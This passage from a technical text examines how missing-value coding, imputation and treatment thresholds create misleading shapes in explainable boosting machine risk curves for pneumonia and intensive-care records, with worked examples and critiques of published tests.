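In the additive model of the pneumonia data, predicted risk is high for heart rates of 10 to 30 beats a minute and of 125 to 200, as a doctor would expect. Between 38 and 125, a range that includes nearly every healthy adult at rest, the curve is flat at +0.22. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this makes no sense, because it means that a normal heart rate raises the odds of death (by about 25%).

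In the dataset, 91% of the patients have a heart rate of 0, and none has a rate between 38 and 125. Apparently, whoever compiled it left out normal readings, and the blanks became zeros. Patients with normal heart rates are therefore at the far left of the plot, where the model adds −0.04, the lowest score on the curve. The curve is centred so that it averages zero over all patients, which means the other 9% must average about +0.4. Between 38 and 125, where there are no patients to fit, the model adds +0.22, a value carried across from the abnormal rates on either side. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to do much the same.

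This does no harm as long as every hospital that uses the model also enters normal rates as 0, because no patient then has a recorded value in the gap. At a hospital that enters the actual reading, a patient with a pulse of 80 would score +0.22 instead of −0.04, a difference of 0.26 that raises a 10% risk to 12.6%. The same would happen for every patient with a normal pulse, so a hospital that used the model to decide admissions would admit some people who could have gone home.

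Underestimating a patient's risk would be worse than overestimating it. The model lowers the risk for a zero because, in these records, a zero nearly always meant a healthy heart. In other records, a zero might stand for a value left blank because staff were too busy resuscitating the patient, and the model would still lower the risk score by 0.04.

Test scores could not reveal the gap, because none of the 4,352 test patients had a heart rate in it either. Researchers had worked with these data since the 1990s without noticing it. Caruana and colleagues found the gap in 2015 from the odd shape of the curve and gave its limits as 40 and 120.

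The same coding causes fewer problems for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Most patients have a 0 for this too, and the model lowers their risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. But the model also gives a low risk to patients with recorded values below 30 (10 to 20 is normal). If another hospital tested everybody, its healthy patients would fall in a range where the curve is based on recorded values.

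A reader can see the lone point at zero only because the data contain zeros. If a developer leaves those cells empty, the EBM software puts the missing values in a separate bin, which InterpretML's *EBM Internals* page says the graphs do not display. On the heart-rate plot, the reader would see a curve for 9% of the patients and nothing for the rest. The page suggests replacing blanks with an extreme value such as −1000, or looking up the missing-value bin's score in the fitted model.

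The position of the missing-value bin also affects fitting. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page, placing missing cases at the low end can affect the scores of the low values next to them. The default setting avoids this by giving missing cases a separate leaf, but it can overfit when only a few values are missing.

### Blood oxygen filled in with the average

The P/F ratio divides the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A low ratio means that the lungs are passing too little oxygen into the blood. In MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care patients, the EBM's curve shows higher risk at low ratios, as it should. But the predicted risk drops suddenly at a ratio of about 323 and jumps back up just above that value.

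The value 323 is the average of the recorded ratios and has no special medical meaning. Chen and colleagues give the average as 323.6, while *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same database, gives 332. Only 40% of the patients had a recorded ratio, and someone had filled in the average for the other 60%. Chen and colleagues explain that clinicians can pinch a fingertip and watch how fast the colour returns. If it returns quickly, they assume the ratio is normal and don't measure it. So most of the 60% had good lungs, and the model learned a low risk for the value that had been filled in for them.

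The model endangers patients whose ratio really is about 323. The curve on either side of the dip shows that their risk is elevated, but the model gives them the same low score as patients whose ratio nobody saw a need to measure. In the heart-rate data, the zeros kept unmeasured patients separate from everyone else. Here both groups have the same value, so the curve cannot be right for both. Additive models built from splines cannot draw such a narrow dip, and Chang and colleagues found that they distort the curve around it instead.

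### Why the accuracy score hardly moves

An invented example shows how little a fault like this costs. A model is right about everyone except 1% of patients, whose true risk is 20% but who get a prediction of 5%. Log loss, a common measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, averaged over patients. For the affected patients:

- with the correct 20%, it is 0.2 × (−ln 0.2) + 0.8 × (−ln 0.8) = 0.500;
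- with the wrong 5%, it is 0.2 × (−ln 0.05) + 0.8 × (−ln 0.95) = 0.640.

The difference is 0.14, but it applies to only one patient in a hundred, so the average log loss rises by only 0.0014. For comparison, predicting the overall death rate of 12.25% for every patient in MIMIC-II would give a log loss of 0.372.

Chang and colleagues tested on 15% of that database, or about 3,700 patients. The affected 1% would be 37 people, of whom about seven would die, compared with the two deaths the model predicted. The EBM's AUC varied with a standard deviation of 0.009 over their five random splits, so the effect of a fault this small would be indistinguishable from random variation.

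In real comparisons, the way missing values are handled also has little effect on performance, at least for the stronger models. In *From raw data to actionable insights*, a study of diabetes data, XGBoost's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 whether the missing values were left in, removed, replaced with the median or estimated from other inputs. A single decision tree's precision varied more, from 0.62 to 0.77. *The Impact of Missing Data Imputation on Model Performance and Explainability* (2024) tested seven imputation methods with EBMs on three datasets, and the best method for accuracy was not the best for explanation. A developer who picks the method with the highest test score may therefore get a worse plot.

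### Values guessed from the other inputs

Estimating each patient's missing value separately is an obvious improvement on filling in the average. MissForest, a popular program, starts by filling every blank with the average. It then trains a random forest to predict one input from all the others, replaces that input's filled values with the predictions, and moves on to the next input, repeating the cycle until the values settle. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the patients most similar to the one with the missing value, comparing only the inputs recorded for both, and averages their values for the missing input.

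Chen and colleagues applied both methods to the P/F ratio. The dip at 323 disappeared, but the filled values were now spread among the low ratios, and they lowered the predicted risk for patients with ratios between 0 and 800.

This happens because both methods learn from patients whom doctors chose to measure. Suppose doctors measure the ratio only when something about a patient worries them. Among patients with the same age and breathing rate, those they measure might average 300 and the others 450. The forest was trained only on the first group, so it fills in about 300 for the others. If 200 patients with a true ratio of 300 have a 20% risk of death, and 300 healthier patients with a filled-in 300 have a 5% risk, the average risk at 300 is 11%. A model that can't otherwise distinguish the two groups would predict 11% for all 500 patients, little more than half the true risk for the sicker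 ones. When this happens at every low ratio, it lowers a whole stretch of the curve without leaving a noticeable spike.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the sophisticated methods could do more harm than filling in the average. That is plausible, but part of their argument depends on a doubtful assumption that the unmeasured patients' true ratios are near 1,000. A healthy person breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, has an arterial oxygen pressure of about 100 mmHg, which gives a ratio of about 480. Values near 1,000 may be recording errors. For example, a patient on 50% oxygen with a pressure of 210 mmHg has a ratio of 420, but if the record wrongly lists 21% oxygen, the ratio comes out as 1,000. The filled-in values are probably still too low, but by less than Chen and colleagues suppose.

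Both methods also left a scatter of small spikes on the curve for urea, so that patients with almost identical readings got different scores.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to see how filled-in values affect a model. Before fitting, the developer adds the input's highest value plus 1 to every filled-in value. If the highest urea reading is 200, a filled-in 40 becomes 241. The EBM then learns separate stretches of one curve for the measured and filled-in values, and the developer subtracts the added amount to plot both over the same range. If the two curves lie close together, the filled-in values are probably harmless. For the P/F ratio, the curve for values filled in by MissForest lay far below the curve for measured values. The method requires a record of which cells were originally blank, and that record is often lost once someone saves the filled-in table.

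Plots of black-box models have the same weakness. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) found that partial dependence and SHAP results can change considerably with the method of imputation. It recommends multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values to show how much the results vary. This gives a more realistic uncertainty band, but it would not have corrected the P/F curve if all the plausible values were based on the patients whom doctors had chosen to measure.

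### A program that looks for the spike

A small dip is easy to overlook when a model has dozens of inputs, so Chen and colleagues wrote a program to detect blanks filled with the average. Filling blanks with the average does not change the average, so the program can use it to find the bin to check in each curve. Filling blanks with the median likewise leaves the median unchanged.

It then needs a measure of how sharply the curve bends at each bin. The usual choice is the second difference, which compares the slope on the right of the bin with the slope on the left. For bins of equal width h and scores f, Chen and colleagues' formula comes to

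(fₖ₊₁ − 2fₖ + fₖ₋₁) / 2h²

With bins of width 10, scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28 lie on a straight line and give 0. A step down, with scores of 0.30, 0.30 and −0.40, gives −0.0035. A dip, with scores of 0.30, −0.40 and 0.28, gives 0.0069, about twice the magnitude of the result for the step.

EBM curves are normally jagged, so the program has to separate real spikes from ordinary roughness. It pools the second differences from all the curves and runs an isolation forest on them. This algorithm repeatedly cuts the data at random places and scores each point by how few cuts separate it from the others. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the program marks about 5% of all bins as outliers. If the bin that contains the average is one of them, the program reports a potentially harmful imputation.

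On MIMIC-II, the detector flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs. One was heart rate, whose spike was so small that the researchers had missed it by eye. The detector flagged none of the inputs that had no missing values.

Those results are encouraging but limited. If 5% of bins are outliers, chance alone could flag about 0.65 inputs out of 13, and nobody has checked whether the four flagged imputations would harm patients. Anyone copying the method should first put the inputs on a common scale, because the formula divides by the square of the bin width. Otherwise, an input with a narrow range, such as blood pH, would produce enormous second differences and keep the others from being flagged. The detector also uses only the average or median, so it would miss the damage from MissForest. Counting repeated values would find a cluster of patients at 323.6 just as well, but it wouldn't show whether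 the cluster had changed the curve's shape.

### Testing whether the blanks are random

How much harm a blank can do depends on why it is there. Statisticians use a classification that Donald Rubin published in 1976, with rather confusing names:

- *Missing completely at random*: every case has the same chance of a blank, as when a technician drops some of the samples.
- *Missing at random*: the chance depends only on other values in the record, as when doctors order a test for everyone over 70 and only some younger patients.
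- *Missing not at random*: the chance depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. The unrecorded normal heart rates are an example.

Chen and colleagues use the EBM to test whether values are missing completely at random. The developer gives all the blanks their own code, such as −5 for bilirubin (a liver test), and fits the model. If the blanks are completely random, patients with blanks are on average like everyone else, and because the curve is centred, their score should be close to 0. The developer then divides the score by its standard error and compares the result with the normal distribution. A result beyond about ±1.96, as Chen and colleagues found for bilirubin in MIMIC-II, is evidence against randomness at the usual 5% level.

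To measure the error rates, they deleted patients' ages from copies of the MIMIC-II data. They deleted ages completely at random in 200 copies and based on the patients' other inputs in another 200. They also ran Little's test, the standard method, on the same copies.

| Share of ages deleted | False alarms, EBM test | False alarms, Little's test | Non-random blanks detected, EBM test | Non-random blanks detected, Little's test |
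|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 88.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 89.0% | 100% |

Little's test raises false alarms close to 5% of the time in every row, as a test at the 5% level should, although Chen and colleagues emphasise that their EBM test raises fewer when 20% or 30% of the values are missing. Little's test also detected every non-random case, while the EBM test missed about one in ten. On these results Little's test is better, but they cover only a single input, and the test assumes normally distributed data. The EBM test has the advantage of coming with the plot, which shows whether patients with blanks have a higher or lower risk, and by how much. However, it can miss blanks that are far from random if they are unrelated to the outcome.

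American birth records show why the size and direction are useful. Chen and colleagues fitted an EBM to predict infant deaths in 2013, and the father's education was blank for two reasons. Some fathers had declined to answer, and their infants had a slightly higher risk, perhaps because these fathers tended to have less schooling. The other blanks, about 10% of records, came from areas that still used a 1989 birth certificate without the question. Infants in this group had a slightly below-average risk, and the test rejected randomness. Although these blanks seem unrelated to the family, the areas with old certificates evidently differed from the rest of the country in other ways.

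If both kinds of blank had shared a single code, the model would have averaged a raised risk with a lowered one, and the code might have looked harmless. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) describes an additive model that uses explicit terms for missingness instead of imputed values and can distinguish between different reasons for a blank.

### Predicting which values are missing

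A developer can also train an EBM to predict whether a value is missing. Chen and colleagues did this for the nine MIMIC-II inputs with missing values, and the AUC was above 0.84 for seven of them. For sodium it was about 0.98, so the other inputs almost completely determine whether a patient has a sodium reading.

The plot for sodium shows why. The most important input to the model for missing sodium is bilirubin, and the curve is flat at −0.4 for every patient with a bilirubin reading, high or low. For patients without one, the score averages +0.93. Laboratories measure bilirubin as part of a comprehensive panel that always includes sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result also has a sodium result. A patient with a sodium result may not have a bilirubin result, because a basic panel includes sodium but not bilirubin. The model for missing bilirubin was much less accurate, with an AUC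 of 0.73.

The plot for urea gives more direct evidence for the idea that doctors skip tests for people who seem well. A urea reading is more likely to be missing when the patient's temperature is normal, between 36 and 37.5°C. This is better support than the usual guess about doctors' reasoning, though it covers only one test in one database.

Missing values help to predict outcomes if they reflect doctors' judgement about which tests to order. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) used records from the university hospital in Leuven to predict bloodstream infections from central lines (catheters that run into a large vein). Adding an indicator for each missing value generally gave better predictions than the other methods. But the model then depends on local habits of ordering tests, and the study does not show what happens when those habits change.

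Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that if the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, no one can recover the distribution of that quantity among untested patients from the records. The unmeasured 60% in MIMIC-II could have had an average P/F ratio of 350 or of 480, and the table of recorded values would look the same.

*MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025), a recent attempt to diagnose blanks automatically, ran into this limit. It trains one classifier to predict the blanks in a column from the whole table and another to predict them from the table without that column. If the first does better, the blanks depend on the column's own values. A third classifier, trained on shuffled blanks, shows how good the predictions would be by chance. On 101 datasets from which Jung and colleagues had deleted values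 themselves, the method identified the right kind of missingness 89% of the time, but the classifiers were given the deleted values. When they were given only the damaged tables, as in real use, the method almost never recognised completely random blanks, because a classifier could predict the blanks from the column's empty cells.

The missing information has to come from outside the table. Shahin and colleagues recommend using measurements that a hospital takes from every patient and, where possible, deliberately varying which patients get a test. For example, a hospital could measure the P/F ratio in a random sample of the patients whose fingertip oxygen readings looked normal.

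## Spotting the effects of medical treatment

Doctors' choices about treatment show up on an effect plot, as their choices about which tests to order do, even when every value in the records is present and correct. Guidelines often set a round number as the threshold for treatment. If the treatment works, patients just past the threshold die less often than patients just short of it, so the curve drops there even though the illness is getting worse. A graph of a continuous measurement is more informative than the asthma graph, which had only two points, "no" and "yes", because the place and direction of a sudden change can suggest what doctors did there.

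### How a treatment rule bends a curve

Suppose that without treatment the risk of death is 5% for every unit of some blood marker, so a patient with a level of 4 has a 20% risk. A treatment halves the risk, and doctors give it to everyone with a level of 4 or more. If a(x) is the share of patients at level x who get the treatment, the risk in the records, in percent, is

R(x) = [1 − a(x)] · 5x + a(x) · 2.5x

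| Marker level | Risk without treatment | Recorded risk, strict rule | Recorded risk, loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3.5 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 15.3% |
| 3.9 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 8 | 40% | 20% | 20% |

Under the strict rule, recorded risk falls by half at a level of 4, which appears on an effect plot as a drop of about 0.8 in log-odds. A patient at 6 would have a 30% risk without treatment, but the recorded risk is 15%, so this patient looks safer than one at 3.9, whose recorded risk is 19.5%. Recorded risk doesn't return to 19.5% until the level reaches 7.8.

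Real doctors weigh more than one number, so in the last column the share of patients treated rises steadily from none at a level of 3 to all at 5. A low hump replaces the jump, peaking at 3.5 and falling until 5. The guideline's threshold is still 4 in this example, so a hump's peak is not a reliable indicator of where the threshold is.

The direction of a jump also matters. A helpful treatment makes recorded risk drop at the level where doctors start it and rise at the level where they stop it. Now suppose the treatment also adds 5 percentage points to every treated patient's risk. The treated and untreated curves then cross at a level of 2, where both are 10%. If doctors started treatment at exactly 2, the recorded curve would bend but not jump. If they started at 4, a patient at 3.9 would have a 19.5% risk that treatment would have reduced to about 14.8%. If they started at 1, treatment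 would harm patients between 1 and 2, and recorded risk would jump from 5% to 7.5% at 1.

Lengerich and colleagues, whose paper on round numbers supplied the log-odds figures for asthma, mainly argue that a jump suggests doctors could save lives by moving the threshold. They consider only deaths, though a treatment may also be scarce, painful or expensive, and they leave weighing such drawbacks against the benefits to future research.

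Eight simulations explored which shapes treatment can produce, combining four kinds of benefit with two kinds of behaviour. The treatment flattened the risk, limited it, lowered the marker or gave a constant benefit, and doctors either followed a threshold strictly or used it as loose guidance. All the oddities were jumps or changes of direction, and the jumps became changes of direction when doctors followed the threshold loosely. Every simulation included a treatment, so the results can't show how often the same shapes arise without one.

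### Jumps and reversals in the pneumonia data

In the pneumonia records, predicted risk is low at low levels of blood urea nitrogen, rises quickly between 30 and 40 mg/dL, and stays level up to 80. Worsening kidney function should keep raising the risk, so Lengerich and colleagues take the plateau as a sign that patients above about 40 received different care. The change is sharper for men than for women, whose risk rises continuously from 30 to 50. They interpret this as doctors following the treatment threshold less strictly for women, but this is a guess because the data don't include treatments.

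The most striking reversal involves creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. Predicted risk falls when creatinine rises above 5 mg/dL, even though that level indicates advanced kidney failure. AdaptInfer's *Death by Round Numbers* (2022), the notes to the research code, reports sharp bends in the risk curve at 3 and 5 mg/dL. As with asthma, a hospital that relied on the model could neglect some of its sickest patients. Worse, a program that searched for ways to lower predicted risk could recommend keeping a patient's creatinine high.

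A history of chest pain is another of these reversals, and it lowers the predicted odds of death more than asthma does. Lengerich and colleagues report that the effects of chronic illness appear in every type of model they fit. This rules out a quirk of the EBM as the explanation, but it doesn't show that treatment is the cause.

The curve for systolic blood pressure fits their explanation less well. Predicted risk jumps up when pressure falls below 80 mmHg, and Lengerich and colleagues attribute the jump to a treatment protocol with a threshold at 80. But low pressure is dangerous, so doctors would start treatment below the threshold, and a helpful treatment should make the risk drop there. The jump could come from a harmful treatment, from care that becomes less effective below 80, or from a steep natural rise that the trees approximate with a step.

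The measurements come from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some patients may already have been receiving treatment when they were measured. A patient with a blood pressure of 85 could have arrived with 70 and responded to fluids.

### Three generations of intensive-care records

Lengerich and colleagues tested whether such patterns change as medicine changes by fitting EBMs to three versions of the MIMIC database, which covers the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 24,509 admissions from MIMIC-II, 27,349 from MIMIC-III and 76,540 from MIMIC-IV. They included only inputs available in at least two versions, and refitted each model on 100 random samples instead of the usual 10 to get better uncertainty bands.

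Two of the patterns fade in later versions of the data. In MIMIC-II, the risk from urea nitrogen rises steeply between 20 and 35 mg/dL and then levels off until 100, but by MIMIC-IV the rise is small. Lengerich and colleagues attribute this to better treatment and the use of urea in scores that combine several measurements. The age curve in the oldest data has jumps at 50, 55 and 60, but these smooth out in later versions.

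A jump at age 80 remains in all three. People's bodies don't change abruptly when they turn 80, so if the jump is real, the most likely cause is a human decision. Doctors may offer less aggressive care from that age, or more patients and families may decline it. Either would raise recorded risk, which is consistent with an upward jump. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that changing how hospitals treat the elderly could remove the jump, but the treatment data they present concern sodium and creatinine, not age.

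The healthy range for sodium is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and predicted risk rises on both sides of it, as a doctor would expect. But the risk starts to fall at 150, and in all three versions patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, doctors give more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards, which is also the usual threshold for moderately high sodium. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that hospitals treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

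The creatinine reversal grew stronger with time. In MIMIC-IV, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls sharply above that. APACHE II, a standard score for how ill a patient is, instead adds risk as creatinine rises, up to its last threshold at 3.5. Use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, increases sharply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that dialysis and closer monitoring have pushed the risk for patients with the highest creatinine below that of patients with healthy kidneys, and that wider use of such care could help patients with lower levels.

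The treatment curves are the best evidence in the paper, because the pneumonia records had nothing like them. But they only partly fit the explanation. Dialysis increases at 6 as risk falls, while the increase at 3 occurs where risk is highest. Doctors may choose dialysis for the sickest patients, which could hide its benefit at 3. The same selection would then apply at 6, so the fall in risk there would need further explanation. All three versions also come from one hospital, so a pattern that persists across them may reflect that hospital's habits or mix of patients.

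### Two automatic tests

Checking dozens of curves by eye is slow, so Lengerich and colleagues wrote a test for each shape. The jump test asks whether the patients' outcomes are more probable under the stepped curve or under one with the step ironed out. Let f be the curve for one input, with thresholds t₁, t₂, … and heights y₁, y₂, …. To test threshold tⱼ, the program makes a copy, f̃, that is the same everywhere except between tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ₊₁. There it draws a straight line:

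f̃(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) · (x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The test statistic is the difference between the two log-likelihoods, where X stands for the patients' inputs and Y for their outcomes:

T = ln P(Y | X, f) − ln P(Y | X, f̃)

A positive T favours the jump. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gives a confidence interval.

The paper then reduces T to a sum of sign(Yᵢ) · [ln f(xᵢ) − ln f̃(xᵢ)] over the patients, treating f as odds, on the ground that the parts of an additive model add up. They add up in log-odds but not in log-likelihood, so for a logistic model this last step does not hold exactly. If ηᵢ is patient i's total log-odds from all inputs, η̃ᵢ is the total with the straightened curve, and Yᵢ is 1 for death and 0 for survival, the correct expression is

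T = Σᵢ { Yᵢ(ηᵢ − η̃ᵢ) − ln[(1 + exp ηᵢ) / (1 + exp η̃ᵢ)] }

The other inputs cancel in the first term but not in the second.

The difference can be large. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% risk under the stepped curve and 12% under the straight one (0.2 higher in log-odds), and 10 of them die. Each survivor adds 0.022 to T and each death subtracts 0.178, for a total of 0.19, which slightly favours the stepped curve, the correct one here. In the simplified sum, with survivors coded as −1, each survivor adds 0.2 and each death subtracts 0.2, for a total of 16. When most patients survive, the simplified sum favours whichever curve is lower for them, even if that curve is wrong. Anyone rebuilding the test can avoid this by computing both log-likelihoods directly from the predicted probabilities.

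It would also be wise to compute them on patients held back from training. The program fitted the stepped curve to the training patients and then replaced part of it with a line, so a comparison on those patients would favor the step.

The other test looks for places where a curve changes direction. It needs the slope at each threshold, which the paper prints as

sⱼ = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ − 1) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

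The "− 1" seems to belong in a subscript, so the numerator should presumably be yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁. With heights of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 at levels 2, 3 and 4, the corrected slope is 0.05, but the printed formula gives −0.475. The printed formula would make nearly every gently rising curve appear to fall.

The program keeps only the signs of the slopes, ignores zeros, and runs a changepoint algorithm to find where the signs switch from mostly positive to mostly negative, or the reverse. In the sequence + + + + − + + − − − − −, it would treat the lone minus as noise and put the change after the seventh sign. Because the algorithm ignores the size of the slopes, a long, slight decline can register as strongly as a steep one, so a reader still has to look at the plot.

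Lengerich and colleagues search only for humps, where risk rises and then falls. Valleys are common and usually no cause for suspicion, because for many measurements the healthy range lies in the middle and both extremes are dangerous. A hump would mean that an illness is most deadly at a moderate level and becomes less deadly as it gets worse, which is rarely true. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has a valley at 1 mg/dL, a healthy level, and a hump at 3.5 mg/dL.

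The rule has exceptions. Under the loose treatment rule in the table above, recorded risk has a valley at 5 that is unrelated to health, though the hump beside it would reveal the pattern. In MIMIC-II, filling in missing oxygen values with the average also produced a valley, which a developer who checks only for humps could miss.

### Could the creatinine hump come from long-term dialysis patients?

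People on long-term dialysis live for years with creatinine levels that would signal an emergency in anyone else. If they make up much of the right-hand end of the plot, the curve could fall there because the patients are different, not because of anything the intensive-care unit does.

Mandelbaum, Lee and colleagues allowed for this in *Empirical Relationships among Oliguria, Creatinine, Mortality, and Renal Replacement Therapy*, which used the same hospital's records. They identified end-stage kidney disease using diagnosis codes, a text search and an admission creatinine above 4 mg/dL, and excluded 1,305 patients, 6.6% of the adults in MIMIC-II. Among the 17,227 patients in their final analysis, mortality was higher when creatinine rose more during the stay. This isn't a direct test of the hump because they measured the increase in creatinine, not its level. Lengerich and colleagues describe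 no such exclusion, so a simple check would be to refit their model without the long-term dialysis patients.

The difference in death rates between the two groups is large enough that it could make mortality fall as creatinine rises. Chan and Ostermann (2013), in *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, review a comparison of 797 patients with end-stage kidney disease and 1,847 whose kidneys had failed suddenly and who needed dialysis. In intensive care, 20.8% of the first group and 54.1% of the second died. If long-term dialysis patients made up 20% of those with a creatinine of 4 and 80% of those with a creatinine of 8 (invented shares), and the rest came from the second group, mortality would fall from 47% to 27% between the two levels with no change in anyone's treatment. The true fall would be smaller, because many patients with sudden kidney injury are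 not ill enough to need dialysis and die less often.

This explanation doesn't easily account for the lowest part of the curve, where Lengerich and colleagues report a risk below the healthy level. In a British database cited in Chan and Ostermann's review, 26.3% of long-term dialysis patients died in intensive care, against 20.8% of patients without end-stage disease, so a change in the mix of patients shouldn't bring the risk that low. But adjusting for how ill patients were narrows the gap. Two studies in the review found about the same one-year mortality in both groups after such an adjustment, and an EBM with many inputs makes a similar adjustment.

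However, *Factors associated with poor outcomes of continuous renal replacement therapy* found similar hospital mortality for sudden and end-stage kidney failure among patients on continuous dialysis. These are the least stable patients, though, and probably not typical of long-term dialysis patients who come to intensive care.

*Trajectory models of serum creatinine and 28-day mortality in critically ill patients* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found no hump among 1,909 people in MIMIC-IV with both sepsis and type 2 diabetes. Adjusted risk rose between 1.5 and 3 mg/dL and then levelled off, with a widening uncertainty band. In the group whose creatinine stayed high, 75.7% had known kidney disease, compared with 11.3% in the group with low, stable levels. Kidney disease doesn't always mean dialysis, and these patients are a narrow subset of the database. Still, the figures make it likely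 that existing kidney disease accounts for at least part of the fall.

### Trials of earlier dialysis

If dialysis did cause the fall, it would make sense to offer it to patients on the hump, as Lengerich and colleagues propose. Randomised trials had already tested something very close to this. Bagshaw, Wald and colleagues (2020) assigned 3,019 critically ill patients with severe kidney injury, in 168 hospitals, to start dialysis within 12 hours or to wait until either a clear need arose or the injury had lasted three days. When they were assigned, the patients' average creatinine was 3.6 mg/dL in one group and 3.4 in the other, almost exactly at the peak of the hump.

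In the early group, 96.8% of patients received dialysis, compared with 61.8% of the waiting group. After 90 days, 43.9% of the early group and 43.7% of the waiting group had died. Among survivors, 10.4% of the early group still depended on dialysis, compared with 6.0% of the waiting group. Adverse events were also more common in the early group.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of timing of continuous renal replacement therapy*, pooled 12 smaller trials in which the early group started with continuous dialysis, the treatment in the MIMIC-IV plot. The relative risk of death within 28 days was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.06, so a modest benefit remains possible. Low blood pressure was 26% more common with an early start. *Differential effect on mortality of the timing of initiation* also concludes, from three large trials with more than 4,000 patients in total,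 that starting at once does not save lives when there is no emergency such as dangerously high potassium.

The trials undercut the inference from "risk is lower where doctors use more dialysis" to "more dialysis would lower risk elsewhere". They don't show that dialysis is useless at very high creatinine levels, since they left out patients who needed it urgently. Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014), in *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, explain why the inference is unsafe. The best point to start a treatment is where the risk with it falls below the risk without it. Finding that point requires a risk curve for each case, and an effect plot has only one curve. They recommend estimating both curves from a randomised trial that enrols patients near the suspected threshold.

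More elaborate analysis of the same records doesn't necessarily settle the question. *The early bird in renal rescue* used MIMIC-IV to imitate a trial of early dialysis in 7,607 patients. One statistical model estimated a 35% lower death rate with early dialysis, while others showed no benefit and possibly harm for the same patients.

### When a jump counts as a treatment effect

Economists and medical statisticians use the regression discontinuity design to estimate treatment effects from thresholds without a trial. The method relies on chance largely deciding who lands just above or just below a cutoff. As Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023) explain in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, a patient with a systolic pressure of 130 mmHg should be much like one with 129, because the accuracy of the device or a badly supported arm can account for the difference.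 If a guideline starts treatment at 130, comparing patients just on either side of that threshold is a little like running a randomised trial.

The crucial assumption is continuity. The average outcome that patients would have with the treatment, and the average they would have without it, must both pass smoothly through the cutoff. Only then can a jump in actual outcomes come from the treatment. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, list checks that can expose a violation, though none can prove that the assumption holds:

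- Characteristics that patients had before treatment, such as age, should not jump at the cutoff.
- The number of patients should not jump there either, since that could mean that someone nudged measurements across the line.
- The result should be similar for wider and narrower windows around the cutoff.
- No effect should appear at false cutoffs, where the rule doesn't change anything.
- The result should survive the removal of the patients closest to the cutoff.

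The researcher also has to know the rule in advance and make sure that no other part of care changes at the same number.

When doctors follow the rule only some of the time, the drop in risk at the cutoff must be divided by the increase in the share of patients treated. In the marker example, suppose that share jumps from 30% to 70% at a level of 4, where treatment lowers the risk from 20% to 10%. Recorded risk is then 17% just below the cutoff and 13% just above. Dividing the 4-point drop by 0.4 gives 10 points, the true effect. Strictly, this is the effect for patients at the cutoff whose treatment depended on which side of it they fell on.

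Cattaneo and Titiunik illustrate the design with a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for suspected clots in the lung. Above a cutoff, usually 500 ng/mL, guidance called for a scan with a contrast dye that doctors feared might damage the kidneys. Patients above the cutoff were about ten years older than those below it across the whole sample, but the difference was much smaller near the cutoff. The estimated effect of the scan on a standard measure of kidney function was −0.4 units, with a confidence interval from −4.9 to 4.0. The interval includes moderate effects in either direction despite the large sample, because only patients near the cutoff contribute much to the estimate.

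These checks are seldom available for a jump on an effect plot. Often nobody knew the threshold beforehand, and a search will generally find one even where none exists. When Giannoni and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients whose risk rose in a smooth line, the usual methods for finding the best cutoff always produced one, close to the middle of the sample. The jump test avoids that bias because it compares only neighbouring parts of a curve, but across dozens of inputs with many steps each, some steps will pass by chance. Cattaneo and colleagues warn against relying mainly on plots even when the rule is known. A hump is even harder to check, because if the share of patients treated rises gradually, there is no jump to analyse.

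Lengerich and colleagues accept much of this. They offer the method as a way to explore data, using the distortion caused by treatment as a clue instead of trying to remove it, and say that firm causal claims will need prospective studies. They acknowledge that their model of treatment is simple, that intensive-care records may not represent other settings, and that some jumps may come from sparse data, for which they rely on the uncertainty bands. They don't want to abolish round-number scores, since doctors under pressure need something quick and consistent. But they also write that the treatments recorded in MIMIC-IV "validate the hypothesis" of treatment effects. That wording is too strong for evidence that treatment and risk change at the same level.

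For creatinine, a proper study design would focus on the sharp increase in continuous dialysis at 6 mg/dL. A researcher would first have to find out whether the hospital had a treatment rule at that level, then compare patients just below 6 with those just above, starting with the share who were on long-term dialysis before they arrived. If that share also jumps at 6, the drop in risk can't be credited to treatment in intensive care.

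## Checking whether a strange shape is real

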